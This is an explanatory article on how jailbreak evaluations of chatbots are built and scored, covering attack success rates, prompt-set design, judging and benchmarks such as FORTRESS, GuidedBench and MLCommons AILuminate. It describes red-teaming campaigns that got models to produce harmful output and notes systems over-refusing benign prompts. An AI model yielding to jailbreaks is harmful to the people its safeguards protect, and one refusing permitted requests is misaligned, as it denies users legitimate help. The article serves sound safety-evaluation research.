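# Large-scale jailbreak evaluation: choosing the prompts, prioritising serious cases and reporting success rates

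## What a jailbreak success rate measures

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an AI system to produce what its safeguards should prevent. Developers train chatbots to refuse requests such as those for help with violence or fraud, and many add filters that block these requests or the answers to them. To test these safeguards, testers send a system many jailbreak prompts, sometimes thousands, and count how often it complies. They usually publish the result as a single percentage, the attack success rate (ASR), but two studies can report the same ASR after counting quite different things. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys and found that 20 evaluated attacks by ASR alone.

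### From request to verdict

In an invented example, a streaming service runs a chatbot that answers questions about its series and has instructed it never to reveal how a series ends. The chatbot and any filters around it are the target system. A tester writes a plain request, "Who is the murderer in the last episode?" This request is a base prompt, which many papers call a "seed" or "behaviour". The tester labels it with a hazard category, the kind of harm it asks for. The category here is revealed endings, but in real tests it might be violent crime or privacy violation.

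The chatbot declines. The tester then applies an attack, a method of rewording or wrapping the base prompt so that the system may comply, and sends the resulting attack prompt. This time the chatbot replies with a long paragraph about the last episode. A judge, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another AI model, must decide whether that reply counts as a success for the attacker. The decision is easy if the reply names the murderer, but the tester also needs a rule for a reply that confidently names the wrong character.

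NIST (2025), the US standards institute, ran a pilot evaluation in which human testers tried to make applications reveal plot spoilers. The spoilers stood in for private, proprietary or dangerous information.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, runs the same steps at scale in version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark. For text systems, it first sends 1,200 base prompts from twelve hazard categories without an attack, and an evaluator model labels each response as violating or non-violating. An attack generator then turns each base prompt into several attack prompts, and the evaluator labels the new responses. The resilience gap is the rate of safe responses to the base prompts minus the rate for the attack prompts. The run without attacks matters because a base prompt that the system answers anyway gives no information about the attack.

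The MLCommons evaluator assesses each response alongside the original base prompt. Xu and colleagues define a judge the same way and leave out the attack prompt, because an attack can change the wording so much that the original intent becomes hard to match.

### The fraction and the quantity behind it

ASR is the number of successful cases divided by the number of cases, but cases can be counted in different ways. Xu and colleagues divide successes by total attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates generally reflect the share of attackers' goals that were met, where each base prompt is one goal. Suppose a tester applies ten attacks to each of 100 base prompts, and 150 of the 1,000 attack prompts succeed, spread over 60 base prompts. The ASR is 15% per attack prompt and 60% per base prompt.

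*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a real example. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 held-out prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Readers can calculate the rate per prompt, about 1.2%, but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users of a deployed system encounter.

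People usually want to know about the wider set of requests that the 328 prompts represent. In February 2026, NIST's *New Report* explained that a percentage on an AI benchmark can either describe performance on a fixed set of questions or estimate performance across the larger set of similar questions. The two uses need different calculations of uncertainty. Statisticians use the term "estimand" for the true quantity that a measured rate is meant to estimate.

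Chouldechova and colleagues, all employees of Microsoft, set out what a tester has to specify before a jailbreak rate has an estimand at all:

- a success criterion, which settles which responses count as undesirable for a given base prompt;
- a distribution of attackers' goals, meaning the population of base prompts of interest and how much weight each kind carries;
- the conditions of attack, such as the attacker's resources and information, and whether the attacker develops the attack on the target system itself or on a different model.

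For one attack and one try, the estimand is then a probability:

$$\alpha = \mathbb{P}_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[s(L(\tau(P)); P) = 1\right]$$

Here $P$ is a base prompt drawn from the goal distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $\tau(P)$ is the attack prompt made from it, and $L(\tau(P))$ is the target system's response. The function $s$ equals 1 when the response truly meets the success criterion. Testers have neither $s$ nor $\mathcal{D}$ to hand. They have a judge $J$ and a list of $n$ base prompts, and with these they compute

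$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(L(\tau(P_i)); P_i).$$

The ASR uses the judge to approximate the criterion and the list to approximate the distribution. If either approximation is poor, the ASR diverges from $\alpha$.

The criterion may also be a poor measure of safety. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a tester who defines an unsafe response as any response containing the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply this precise definition without error, but the resulting rate would have nothing to do with safety. Testers can also reasonably disagree about the criterion. In its spoiler task, NIST counted two things as violations: giving away the plot, and withholding harmless information, such as which other shows the main actors had appeared in. A tester who counts only plot spoilers will get a different rate from the same conversations.

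### When two rates can be compared

Most readers see attack success rates (ASRs) in comparisons, either between two systems or between a new attack and an old one. Chouldechova and colleagues begin with a hypothetical example in which a new jailbreak method scores 65% on some system and an existing method scores 40%. They compare this with a hypothetical clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on standard care.

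The statement that 65 exceeds 40 describes the patients in the trial. The claim that the treatment would also save more patients outside the trial is an inference, which depends on who took part and how many. The claim that the treatment is superior is an evaluation, which side effects or cost might overturn even if the inference holds. Someone who says that one jailbreak "works better" than another, or that one system is safer, makes all three kinds of claim at once, usually with evidence only for the description.

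The authors give two requirements that together make a comparison of ASRs meaningful. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the two estimands must be quantities that it makes sense to compare. If the trial had compared two-year survival under the new treatment with three-year survival under standard care, no sample size would have made the comparison meaningful. The authors think no reasonable medical study would do this, but they find that jailbreak studies commonly do the equivalent. The clearest example is comparing a method that gets hundreds of tries per base prompt with a method that gets one. Less obvious mismatches can arise when one study tunes its attack on the same base prompts it reports results for while another uses prompts its attack has never seen, or when one study uses a single wrapper for every request while another builds a new attack for each.

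Comparisons between hazard categories can also mislead, because nobody has calibrated the difficulty of the prompts. If a system complies with 60% of the prompts about adult content and 20% of those about hate speech, the gap may reflect easier prompts rather than a weakness on adult content. But if each set reflects the harmful requests that users actually send, the difference does show which kind the system complies with more often in practice.

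The other requirement is measurement validity, which means that each ASR has to measure its own estimand accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues take their main example from a comparison of jailbreak methods by Chu and colleagues, who wrote 160 base prompts, ten for each of 16 categories in the usage policies of large AI providers. With no attack applied, the reported success rate ranged from 31% to 52% across models, and in some categories it reached 80 to 94%. Either these models had almost no safeguards or the prompts were not harmful. The prompts themselves suggest the second explanation. One is a question about how creators of adult content manage their online presence. Of the ten prompts on political activities, the reviewers found one whose answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven borderline cases and two that were clearly acceptable. Chu and colleagues had reported success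 above 80% in that category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though OpenAI banned such uses. If the reviewers' judgments are right, that figure is poor evidence that anyone defeated a safeguard.

The judge can also make a comparison unfair if it errs more often on one system's answers than on another's. Even an identical procedure doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If a developer trains the next version of a system on the test prompts, perhaps without knowing it, the test no longer measures what it did for the earlier version.

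### Existence, frequency and effort

Three questions about a failure each call for a different kind of prompt set: whether it can happen at all, how often it happens over a defined population of prompts, and whether a determined attacker can make it happen. People often use one test to answer all three.

One confirmed, reproducible example is enough to show that a failure can happen. The prompts need not be representative, so the best set for this purpose is an exploratory one, in which specialists write prompts by hand and follow up whatever looks promising. This is the traditional work of a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft staff, describes red teaming as emulating real attacks on whole products, which goes beyond what model safety benchmarks cover. Chouldechova and colleagues call a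 confirmed example of failure an "existence proof" and exempt it from their argument because it involves no rate. A search that finds no failures does not rule out rare ones.

Testers can use the same data to show that failures exist or to describe how often they occur, and the two uses can give very different impressions. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran an automated attacker against Anthropic's models for a few days. Claude Opus 4.8 resisted even the most successful family of attacks 89% of the time. It also produced 1,315 harmful responses, each confirmed by at least four of five AI judges. That is far more than enough to prove that the failures exist, but the count can't show how frequent they are without the number of attempts, because a longer campaign would have found more.

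To measure how often jailbreaks succeed, evaluators need to choose a population before the test and use a set of prompts that represents it. A large set with a fixed composition suits this purpose if its builders can say which population it samples. If the population is real use, the natural source is a sample of real conversations. Kaur shows why a substitute is risky. A system could pass every prompt in a test set and still fail on most of what users send, if the failures occur on kinds of prompts that the test set barely covers. Evaluators can't rule this out from the test result without a further assumption about how the test prompts relate to what users send.

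Kaur also compared the wording of two widely used collections of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real users. The collections' prompts had an average similarity score of 0.18 to 0.19 with one another and about 0.06 with the user queries. This is good evidence that the collections do not represent ordinary traffic, though their designers never intended them to. The comparison does not show how closely they resemble the traffic of real attackers because, as far as Kaur knows, nobody has published a large sample of it.

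A determined attacker changes the next prompt after each refusal, so a fixed set of prompts is a poor way to measure what that attacker can do. A better test lets a skilled person or program pursue a few serious goals freely and measures the effort each one takes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, does this. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that the time the Institute's team needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models over six months. That fits the 40-fold difference between two models in the Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The team still jailbroke every system it tested. More recently, the same team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A success rate would not show the increase in time, because it would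 be 100% both before and after.

Kaur counts such a campaign as one trial, even if the expert sends a hundred prompts, each shaped by the last reply. A failed campaign is informative only if the same team would probably have broken a weaker system. Suppose, in Kaur's made-up example, that a team breaks unsafe systems in 90% of campaigns and acceptably safe ones in 10%. A failure is then nine times as likely against a safe system as against an unsafe one. If the team instead breaks safe systems in 85% of campaigns, a failure is only one and a half times as likely, and the developer learns little from it. Kaur therefore wants testers to try their procedure on a reference model with a known weakness and publish the result, which almost none do.

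### Sampling error and bias

Suppose the streaming service's chatbot gives away endings in response to 10% of all the attack prompts in the population the tester has defined. A tester who draws 100 of them at random might measure a success rate of 7% or 13%. This chance difference from the true rate is called sampling error, and using four times as many independent prompts halves its typical size.

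Now suppose that a fifth of the base prompts ask for something harmless, such as who plays the detective. The chatbot answers all of these, and the judge counts every answer as a success. The expected ASR rises from 10% to 28%, because the harmless fifth contributes 20 points and the other four fifths contribute 8. This error is bias, and adding more prompts of the same kind doesn't remove it. Going from 100 prompts to 10,000 would narrow the 95% confidence interval from about 9 points either side of the measured rate to about 1 point, but the measured rate would still be close to 28%.

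Chouldechova and colleagues focus mainly on bias, and warn that confidence intervals and significance tests do not address it. A biased rate can still be useful. If the same harmless prompts inflate the rates of two versions of one chatbot equally, the tester can still tell which version is worse, but someone has to check that the inflation is equal.

Testers can do some of the checking with little effort by running the base prompts without any attack and reading the ones that the system answers. In the set by Chu and colleagues, the obvious categories to check first were those where models complied with 80 to 94% of the unmodified prompts.

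## Small collections written by hand

A team that works with a few hundred prompts can write and read every one of them. The writers may be specialists in a subject such as weapons or fraud, contractors who attack AI systems full time, or members of the public who earn a small fee per task. A writer typically picks a harmful goal, tries a wording on one or more systems, reads the replies and revises the wording. The collected prompt is often the finished attack. Unless the collection also includes the plain request, testers can't check how the system would have answered it.

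### What human writers contribute

People who choose their own approach sometimes find failures that nobody had thought to list. Chouldechova and colleagues call these "unknown unknowns".

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early search of this kind, in which Anthropic had 324 crowdworkers in the United States hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots and try to make them say harmful things. The workers saw a short list of example topics and otherwise chose their own. Some results surprised the researchers, such as a small group of subtle attempts to draw out misinformation. Reviewers later sorted a sample of the conversations using 20 topic labels and often chose "Other". Writers working strictly from those labels would probably have missed some of these attacks.

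Even with open instructions, the collection missed some types of attack. The models' training data included computer code, but the researchers saw no attacks that asked for malicious programs. Anthropic staff also found successful types of attack that do not appear in the published data.

Expert writers can tell whether an answer would help someone do harm. In Ganguli and colleagues' study, some crowdworkers asked for instructions for making bombs or methamphetamine, but the researchers did not know whether these workers knew enough to judge the answers. A confident but useless recipe looks like a successful jailbreak to someone who knows no chemistry.

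A person can also adapt to the system's replies. In earlier tests with fixed prompts, Anthropic found that its models became less toxic when it placed 14 example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant before the user's message. The same measure made no discernible difference against the crowdworkers. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed prompts may have been less adversarial than live conversation, which would mean that the earlier tests overstated how well the examples worked as a safeguard.

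A written collection keeps only part of this advantage. The final wording of a prompt may reflect many rounds of trial and error against one system, but when testers send it to another system, nobody reacts to the reply.

### Anthropic's 38,961 attacks

The Anthropic collection is large, with 38,961 attacks, most of them conversations of one to four turns. But about 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, an average of more than 600 each, compared with fewer than 30 each for everyone else. Most workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations, and some raised their output by reusing a template that asked for an insulting word for a group, changing only the group and the word's first letter.

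Anthropic tested twelve models, in three sizes and four types, but aimed nearly half of the attacks at one of them because it needed those conversations as training data. After every message, workers saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, which gave each attempt two chances to succeed. They then rated their own success from 0 to 4, and on average reported success about 35% of the time.

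Other people often disagreed with these ratings. Three reviewers reread each of 1,000 conversations. Ganguli and colleagues then measured agreement among the reviewers and the original worker on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.32 for the full ratings and 0.49 when the researchers reduced them to success or failure. The 35% figure therefore depends on what each worker counted as a success, as well as on who took part and which models they faced.

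The comparison between models is more reliable because Anthropic assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which model they had. The main differences between models remained when the researchers controlled for the most prolific workers and for workers' skill.

### Scale AI's 1,000 prompts

Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, ran a leaderboard called *Adversarial Robustness* that ranked models by their responses to 1,000 human-written prompts. The company retired the leaderboard in January 2025, so the scores are out of date, but it described its methods in useful detail.

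Ten full-time red teamers wrote the prompts. They had passed three rounds of interviews, which included live attempts to get harmful output from openly available models. Their backgrounds included chemistry, medical research, rhetoric and special education, because Scale AI wanted a range of viewpoints as well as technical skill.

The company took several steps to avoid favouring any model on the leaderboard:

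- The writers produced 91.5% of the prompts without aiming at a particular model.
- They practised on three models from outside the leaderboard, and Scale AI left the 212 practice prompts out of the set.
- A member of the safety team who had written none of the prompts and seen no responses made the final selection, removing duplicates and clearly poor prompts.

These steps could not remove the influence of the writers' earlier practice, which was mostly on Llama 2, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Scale AI acknowledged that this could bias the results against those models, because the writers knew their weaknesses, or in their favour, if their developers had already trained them on earlier attacks. The ten writers also shared an office and developed their methods together, so their prompts were probably more alike than if they had worked separately.

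The judging rules divided responses into three levels: not harmful, low harm and high harm. Low harm covered content on which developers disagree, such as graphic violence or sexualised material. High harm covered responses that are harmful by almost any standard, such as hate speech. Scale AI ranked models only by their number of high-harm responses, so that disputes over company policy would not decide the order. It also reported the count that included low-harm responses for reference.

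### FORTRESS

Scale AI's later collection, *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), is narrower. It covers three domains that matter to national security and public safety: chemical, biological, nuclear and other weapons; political violence and terrorism; and criminal and financial activity. It leaves out cyberattacks, partly because they are hard for automated judges to grade.

Experienced red teamers probed several leading models in March and April 2025 and then wrote single-message attack prompts. An independent expert reviewed every prompt to confirm that it tested a safeguard against a real risk in one of these domains. According to Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard page, the full set has 1,010 prompts. The company published 500 of them and keeps the others private so developers cannot train on them.

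Each attack prompt has a benign counterpart on a similar topic. In one pair, about a famous robbery of 1950, the attack prompt is a request for an updated version that would defeat modern security systems, and the benign prompt is a request for the history. The benign prompts show whether a system achieves a low risk score by refusing everything on a sensitive subject. On the leaderboard, OpenAI's o3 has a risk score of 16.0 and refused 7.4% of the benign prompts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a risk score of 13.0 but refused 21.1%. DeepSeek R1 has a risk score of 74.4 and refused only 0.5%.

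The risk score is based on a separate rubric that experts wrote for each attack prompt. Each rubric has four to seven yes/no questions about whether the response contains specific content that would help an attacker beyond what is easy to find elsewhere. Three AI models answer each question, and the majority decides. A response's score is the percentage of questions answered "yes", and the system's score is the average over all attack prompts.

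This average is not an ASR, even though both run from 0 to 100. A system would score 20 if a fifth of its responses met every item in the rubric and the rest met none, or if every response met a fifth of the items. These two systems might pose quite different risks.

The rubrics also have judges check whether content is present, not whether it is correct, so FORTRESS can overstate the danger of a system that answers wrongly. *Fool's Gold* (2026), a paper on a defence that makes an attacked model give false details, tested this by mechanically falsifying 24 high-scoring responses. None lost any rubric credit. The sample is small, but the result fits the design of the rubrics.

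Later researchers have reused the collection and tried to fill its gaps. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025) combined 180 of its prompt pairs with 200 machine-generated prompts, spread evenly over four weapons domains, to cover topics that existing tests had missed. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) adapted the approach to South Korea, replacing American places with Korean ones in culturally specific prompts and changing the rubrics to match.

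### Why these sets rarely give a population rate

Suppose writers draft 1,000 prompts, and two chatbots each fail on 100 of them, with only a chance overlap. If the writers keep only the 100 prompts that the first chatbot failed on, it will fail on 100% of the finished test, while the second will fail on about 10%. Both chatbots failed on 10% of the original drafts, so the first result is far too high, and the second is close only because the overlap was due to chance.

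Real writers are less extreme, but they favour prompts they expect to work. Knight and colleagues wanted hard prompts and acknowledge that choosing them against particular models is "generally unfair" in comparisons. To reduce this unfairness, they developed about a fifth of the prompts on models from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the last fifth on models from other developers.

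That makes the comparison fairer among the models of spring 2025, but not between them and later models. The lowest risk score on the leaderboard has fallen from 13.0 to 8.2 as Scale AI has added newer models. Better safeguards may explain the drop, but the newer models may also score lower because the prompts weren't chosen for their success against them, or because developers have had access to half of the prompts since 2025. The scores alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

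Having few writers is also a problem. If one writer submits 600 versions of the same insult, a system that refuses the first will probably refuse most of the others, so the 600 prompts provide much less information than 600 unrelated ones. A single writer's habits can also change the overall rate. Scale AI removed duplicates, but its ten writers still contributed 100 prompts each on average.

The finished set also doesn't show how hard the writers had to work. Knight and colleagues note that a red teamer may spend hours finding one vulnerability. If a writer stops as soon as a draft works, a prompt that took 50 drafts looks the same in the collection as one that worked immediately. A tester would need the missing failed drafts to calculate how often attempts succeed.

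A hand-written set could still provide an estimate of a population rate if its writers first defined the population, drew topics from it at random and kept every prompt, whether or not it worked. None of the three collections was built this way, and the method would have made poor use of the writers' judgement in finding new failures.

### When careful writers test the wrong thing

A prompt can pass a careful manual review and still fail to test the intended rule. The 160 questions by Chu and colleagues passed such a review, yet only one in ten of those in the Political Activities category is a clear policy violation.

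Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) built the set in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* to be more varied than earlier collections, one of which had 24 questions about bombs. They picked questions from those collections by hand, removed duplicates and unsuitable ones, and had a language model generate more, which they screened themselves. Two people then checked that every question fell under its violation category.

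The categories came from a policy that Chu and colleagues had compiled from the rules of five companies. Chouldechova and colleagues instead compared the ten political questions with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They also asked whether an answer would break the rules, which matters more than whether the question sounds forbidden.

Many of the questions ask whether the system can do something prohibited but don't ask it to do so. One asks if it can provide persuasive scripts for calling constituents. Meta's Llama 3 answered with a generic template that left blanks for the candidate's name and office. OpenAI's policy prohibited campaign material aimed at specific groups, so the reviewers called the question borderline. The only question that was a clear violation asked how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages, and Llama 3 refused to answer it.

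Chu and colleagues reported a success rate above 80% for this category. That one question can account for at most 10 percentage points of it, so at least 70 must have come from questions that were borderline or harmless under OpenAI's rules.

The audit is also limited because the paper's authors did the reviewing and published a detailed verdict on only one category. Other readers might settle the seven borderline cases differently. The political category had unusually high reported success, so the questions in other categories may be sounder. Even so, ten questions are few enough for outsiders to check, and readers can use the published reasons to dispute any verdict.

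### How much 200 questions can settle

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *GuidedBench*, a small collection, to avoid such faults. They began with 1,823 questions from six existing collections, kept 200 and rewrote most of those. They rejected questions that were vague, that a system had no reason to refuse, or whose answers would be equally useful for an innocent purpose. For most topics, they also required every target system to refuse the question when it was asked without a jailbreak, which makes it easier to attribute a later success to the attack.

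Every question has its own scoring guide, which lists an average of 4.3 things that an answer useful to an attacker would contain. Six safety experts reviewed the guides. Writing and reviewing a guide for each question is more practical with 200 questions than with 10,000. A small set also limits the total number of queries when an attack needs many for each question.

Huang and colleagues defend the size of the set with a bootstrap analysis. They drew 1,000 random samples from the existing results at each of several sizes, from 10 questions to 200, and measured how much the score varied between samples. The 95% confidence interval narrowed rapidly up to about 100 questions and more slowly after that. At 200 questions it was 6.21 percentage points wide on average, or about 3 points either side of the score. They argue that 200 questions are enough to tell attack methods apart, because the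 methods typically differ by more than 10 points.

The argument holds for large differences. The best of their ten methods averaged 29.5% and the worst 0.4%, and no plausible sampling error could reverse that order. But their own results only half support the claim that differences are typically this large, since only 22 of the 45 pairs of methods differ by more than 10 points in overall average. Some methods ran on fewer target systems than others, so a comparison on a single system is fairer. On Llama 3.1, which was tested with all ten methods, 23 pairs differ by more than 10 points. Other pairs are much closer, such as the two methods with overall averages of 13.8% and 12.4%, and an interval this wide gives little evidence of which of those is better.

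The width of 6.21 points also depends on the scoring. A response that contains half of the items in the guide counts as half a success, and such partial scores usually vary less than yes/no verdicts. With yes/no verdicts and a success rate near 50%, 200 independent questions give an interval about 14 points wide. If two attacks had true success rates of 40% and 50%, and each were tested on its own 200 questions with yes/no verdicts, the test would have only about an even chance of detecting the difference. Testing both attacks on the same questions usually raises that chance.

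A set of this size is too small to detect rare failures reliably. If a system fails on one prompt in 1,000, there is an 82% chance that 200 random prompts will reveal no failure. A system can therefore show no successful jailbreaks in the test and still fail often enough to matter a great deal in a widely used product.

Single hazard categories have the same problem, and the topics that most need expert writers can have the least precise results. The largest category in GuidedBench has 27 questions. Terrorism has six and crimes against children has four, so one changed verdict on crimes against children would move a yes/no success rate by 25 percentage points. FORTRESS is larger, but its 500 public prompts include just 30 on biological weapons and nine on illegal weapons. If 20% of 30 independent prompts succeeded, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 14 percentage points either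 side.

The bootstrap cannot detect bias in the choice of questions either, because every sample comes from the same 200.

The table compares small hand-written sets with large ones, where programs or AI models usually generate most of the attack prompts. The precision figures assume independent prompts, yes/no verdicts and a success rate near 50%.

| | Small hand-written set | Large set |
|---|---|---|
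| **Purpose** | Finding new failures, examining serious goals closely, comparing systems or attacks that differ widely | Estimating rates for a defined population and for separate hazard categories |
| **Authorship** | A few experts or contractors, sometimes with crowdworkers | Programs or AI models that vary base prompts, with people setting the rules |
| **Coverage** | Detailed on subjects the writers know, with gaps elsewhere and sometimes fewer than ten prompts in a category | Broad, with a planned number of prompts in each category |
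| **Judging** | Often a separate rubric for each prompt, which experts can write and check | Usually one general rule that an AI judge applies, with people checking a sample |
| **Precision** | With 200 prompts, about 7 points either side at 95% confidence | With 10,000 prompts, about 1 point either side at 95% confidence |
| **Typical error** | Writers favour prompts they expect to work, and a few people's habits shape the result | Near-copies or harmless prompts pass unread, and the judge repeats the same mistake many times |

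## How prompt sets of thousands are built

People building a set of thousands of prompts can't give each one the attention that a few experts can give to each of 200 prompts, so they rely on rules for what to ask, how many prompts of each kind to collect and which ones to reject. MLCommons has published its rules for two linked benchmarks. AILuminate tests how chatbots respond to harmful requests that have little or no disguise. The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark uses some of those requests as base prompts and applies attacks to them.

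### Choosing a population and dividing it

A builder first has to decide whose requests the set should represent. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) covers single messages to a general-purpose chatbot from two kinds of malicious or vulnerable user. "Naive" users ask directly for what they want. "Knowledgeable" users understand a little about safeguards and may add a misleading context, such as a claim to be a safety researcher. Neither group includes experts who revise each prompt after seeing the last reply. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues expect such experts to get unsafe responses substantially more often.

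The builder then divides the population into strata, groups to sample and report separately. AILuminate has twelve hazard categories. Five cover physical harm, such as violent crime and indiscriminate weapons, and five cover other harms, such as defamation and hate. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, are harmful only in some settings. Each of AILuminate's two prompt sets has 1,000 prompts per category, split evenly between the two kinds of user.

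Using the same number of prompts for each category gives a rare but serious category as much coverage as a common one, but the overall rate then doesn't reflect how often people make each kind of request. Suppose a chatbot responds unsafely to 20% of prompts for sexual content and 2% of prompts about weapons. With equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 11%. If nine in ten harmful requests in real use were for sexual content and the rest were about weapons, it would be about 18%. A tester who knows the real mix can reweight the category rates to match it.

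A large jailbreak test also needs to divide its prompts by type of attack. Testers can apply the same attack to requests about fraud or weapons, so hazards and attacks form a grid. Version 0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark filled the whole grid by applying every attack to each of its 1,200 base prompts. This prevented an easy attack from being paired mostly with easy prompts.

The benchmark's designers still had to choose which attacks to include in the full grid. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) found in *AILuminate Security* that the two most effective attacks had a large impact on the overall score and the least effective had almost none. The benchmark weighted all attacks equally. If two attacks each raise a chatbot's unsafe rate by 50 percentage points and eight others each raise it by 5, the average rise is 14 points. Adding ten more 5-point attacks lowers the average to 9.5, although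 the chatbot is no safer.

Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) present version 0.7 of the MLCommons taxonomy of attacks in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*. They argue that test sets built without a taxonomy tend to fill up with well-publicised styles of attack and neglect others that work differently. An auditor also can't check a claim of broad coverage without a list of what should be covered.

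The taxonomy sorts attacks by how they manipulate the system, regardless of the harm they aim at. Its four families divide into eight categories and then into seventeen mechanisms. Role-play and encoding, for example, are in different categories. An attack that combines several methods goes under its dominant mechanism, so that no attack is counted twice. The taxonomy also ranks mechanisms in three tiers. Benchmark scores come from the first tier, and the other two are for wider research.

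### Finding the base prompts

Builders have three main sources of prompts: paid writers, language models and records of what users have typed.

MLCommons commissioned three suppliers to provide the prompts for AILuminate, after considering more than 25 organisations and inviting six to submit full proposals. Using three suppliers limits the influence of any one company's habits, though each still provided about a third of the set. The suppliers could use language models but had to record whether a model had written or translated any part of a prompt.

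Ghosh and colleagues decided against recorded conversations, which they considered almost impossible to use because of users' privacy and the nature of the prompts. MLCommons instead had fifteen volunteers each read 30 to 50 of the commissioned prompts to check whether they were realistic. The volunteers read at most 750 prompts across four languages, from a set with about 24,000 per language. A sample this small could reveal a supplier whose prompts were generally unrealistic, but not every unrealistic prompt.

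Translation can also make prompts unrealistic. The suppliers could produce the Hindi set partly by machine translation, with human revision. To address the limits of that approach, MLCommons commissioned Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, to create 1,000 Hindi prompts on hate and 1,000 on sex-related crimes. Tattle worked with social workers, psychologists, journalists and researchers.

Language models can produce far more prompts than commissioned writers can. An older example is WildJailbreak, which Jiang, Rao and colleagues released in 2024 with their paper *WildTeaming at Scale*. They searched real chatbot conversations for tactics users had tried to get round safeguards, and grouped these into about 5,700 clusters. A language model then combined the tactics with harmful requests. The finished set has about 262,000 pairs of prompts and responses, intended mainly for safety training.

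WildJailbreak is about eleven times the size of AILuminate's English set, but size alone doesn't make it a better sample. Its tactics came from real users, but a model wrote the prompts and determined how often each combination appeared. AILuminate has no link to recorded attacks, but it has a planned number of prompts for each hazard category and type of user. A tester who wants varied attacks has reason to prefer WildJailbreak, while AILuminate is better for comparing rates between hazard categories.

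Large fixed sets also become less useful as developers train on them. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) proposes running existing attacks against a few development models to create a pool of candidate prompts, then selecting an effective subset as the benchmark. Testers can repeat the process when the old prompts have leaked or newer systems refuse them all. However, results from two editions of the benchmark are hard to compare because both the prompts and the systems have changed.

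### Removing duplicates and checking for harm

Repetition is a common fault in safety datasets, according to *Position* (2025), a paper on weaknesses in safety evaluation. A program can easily find exact copies, but near-duplicates are harder to find because they can share few words, as in "Who is the murderer in the last episode?" and "Who turns out to be the killer in the finale?" To find near-duplicates, builders usually convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compare the lists and remove one prompt from any pair whose similarity exceeds a chosen limit.

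Choosing the limit takes judgement. If it is too high, hundreds of rewordings remain and the set seems to contain more information than it does. If it is too low, the program may remove requests that differ in one important word, such as the name of a chemical. A person should therefore read some of the pairs on either side of the limit.

To prevent repetition in AILuminate, MLCommons required suppliers to write new prompts and accepted variants only if they were not essentially the same request. Suppliers who generated prompts from a template also had to hand over the template, so that MLCommons could see which prompts had a common origin even if their wording differed.

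Builders next check whether each request is harmful. They can ask people to read the prompts, as Chu and colleagues did with their 160 questions, or send the prompts to several systems without an attack and look at the responses. The second method is practical for thousands of prompts, but the systems may all answer a harmful request or all refuse a harmless one that sounds alarming.

Builders can also add benign counterparts to harmful prompts, as Scale AI did in FORTRESS. WildJailbreak includes benign prompts written as plain requests and others written in the style of jailbreaks. The jailbreak-style ones are important for testing attacks, because a system may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request is harmless.

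The Jailbreak Benchmark has no such counterparts. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that developers may train systems to reject harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. They advise readers to consider the results alongside general capability scores, since a system that does nothing is perfectly safe. In future they may test separately for refusals caused by a prompt's style and those caused by its content.

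### Public and private halves

AILuminate has more than 24,000 prompts per language. To limit the risk that developers train on the test, MLCommons divides them into a practice set of 12,000, which developers can use to find problems, and a private official set of 12,000, which it uses for grading. MLCommons calls the whole practice set public, but Ghosh and colleagues describe only 10% of it as openly available, with the rest available on request.

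MLCommons assigned prompts from the same pool at random to the practice and official sets, so a system that hasn't been trained on the practice set should score about the same on both. If a system does much better on the practice prompts, it has probably learned those prompts instead of becoming safer in general. MLCommons also keeps reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set and use to watch for the same kind of problem.

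Some benchmark builders prefer to make prompts public. JailbreakBench, an older academic benchmark, requires researchers to publish their attack prompts so that others can reproduce the results. Outsiders can also find faults in public prompts, as critics did with Chu and colleagues' questions. With a private set, readers have to trust the builder or an auditor. MLCommons keeps its full records for authorised reviewers, and one of its member organisations has examined the attack code.

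The privacy of the prompts also affects which systems MLCommons can test. Version 1.0 of the Jailbreak Benchmark covers only open-weight models, which their developers have published for others to run, so MLCommons can control who keeps the prompts. If it sent them to a company's own service, the company might store them, and the terms of service might forbid such tests.

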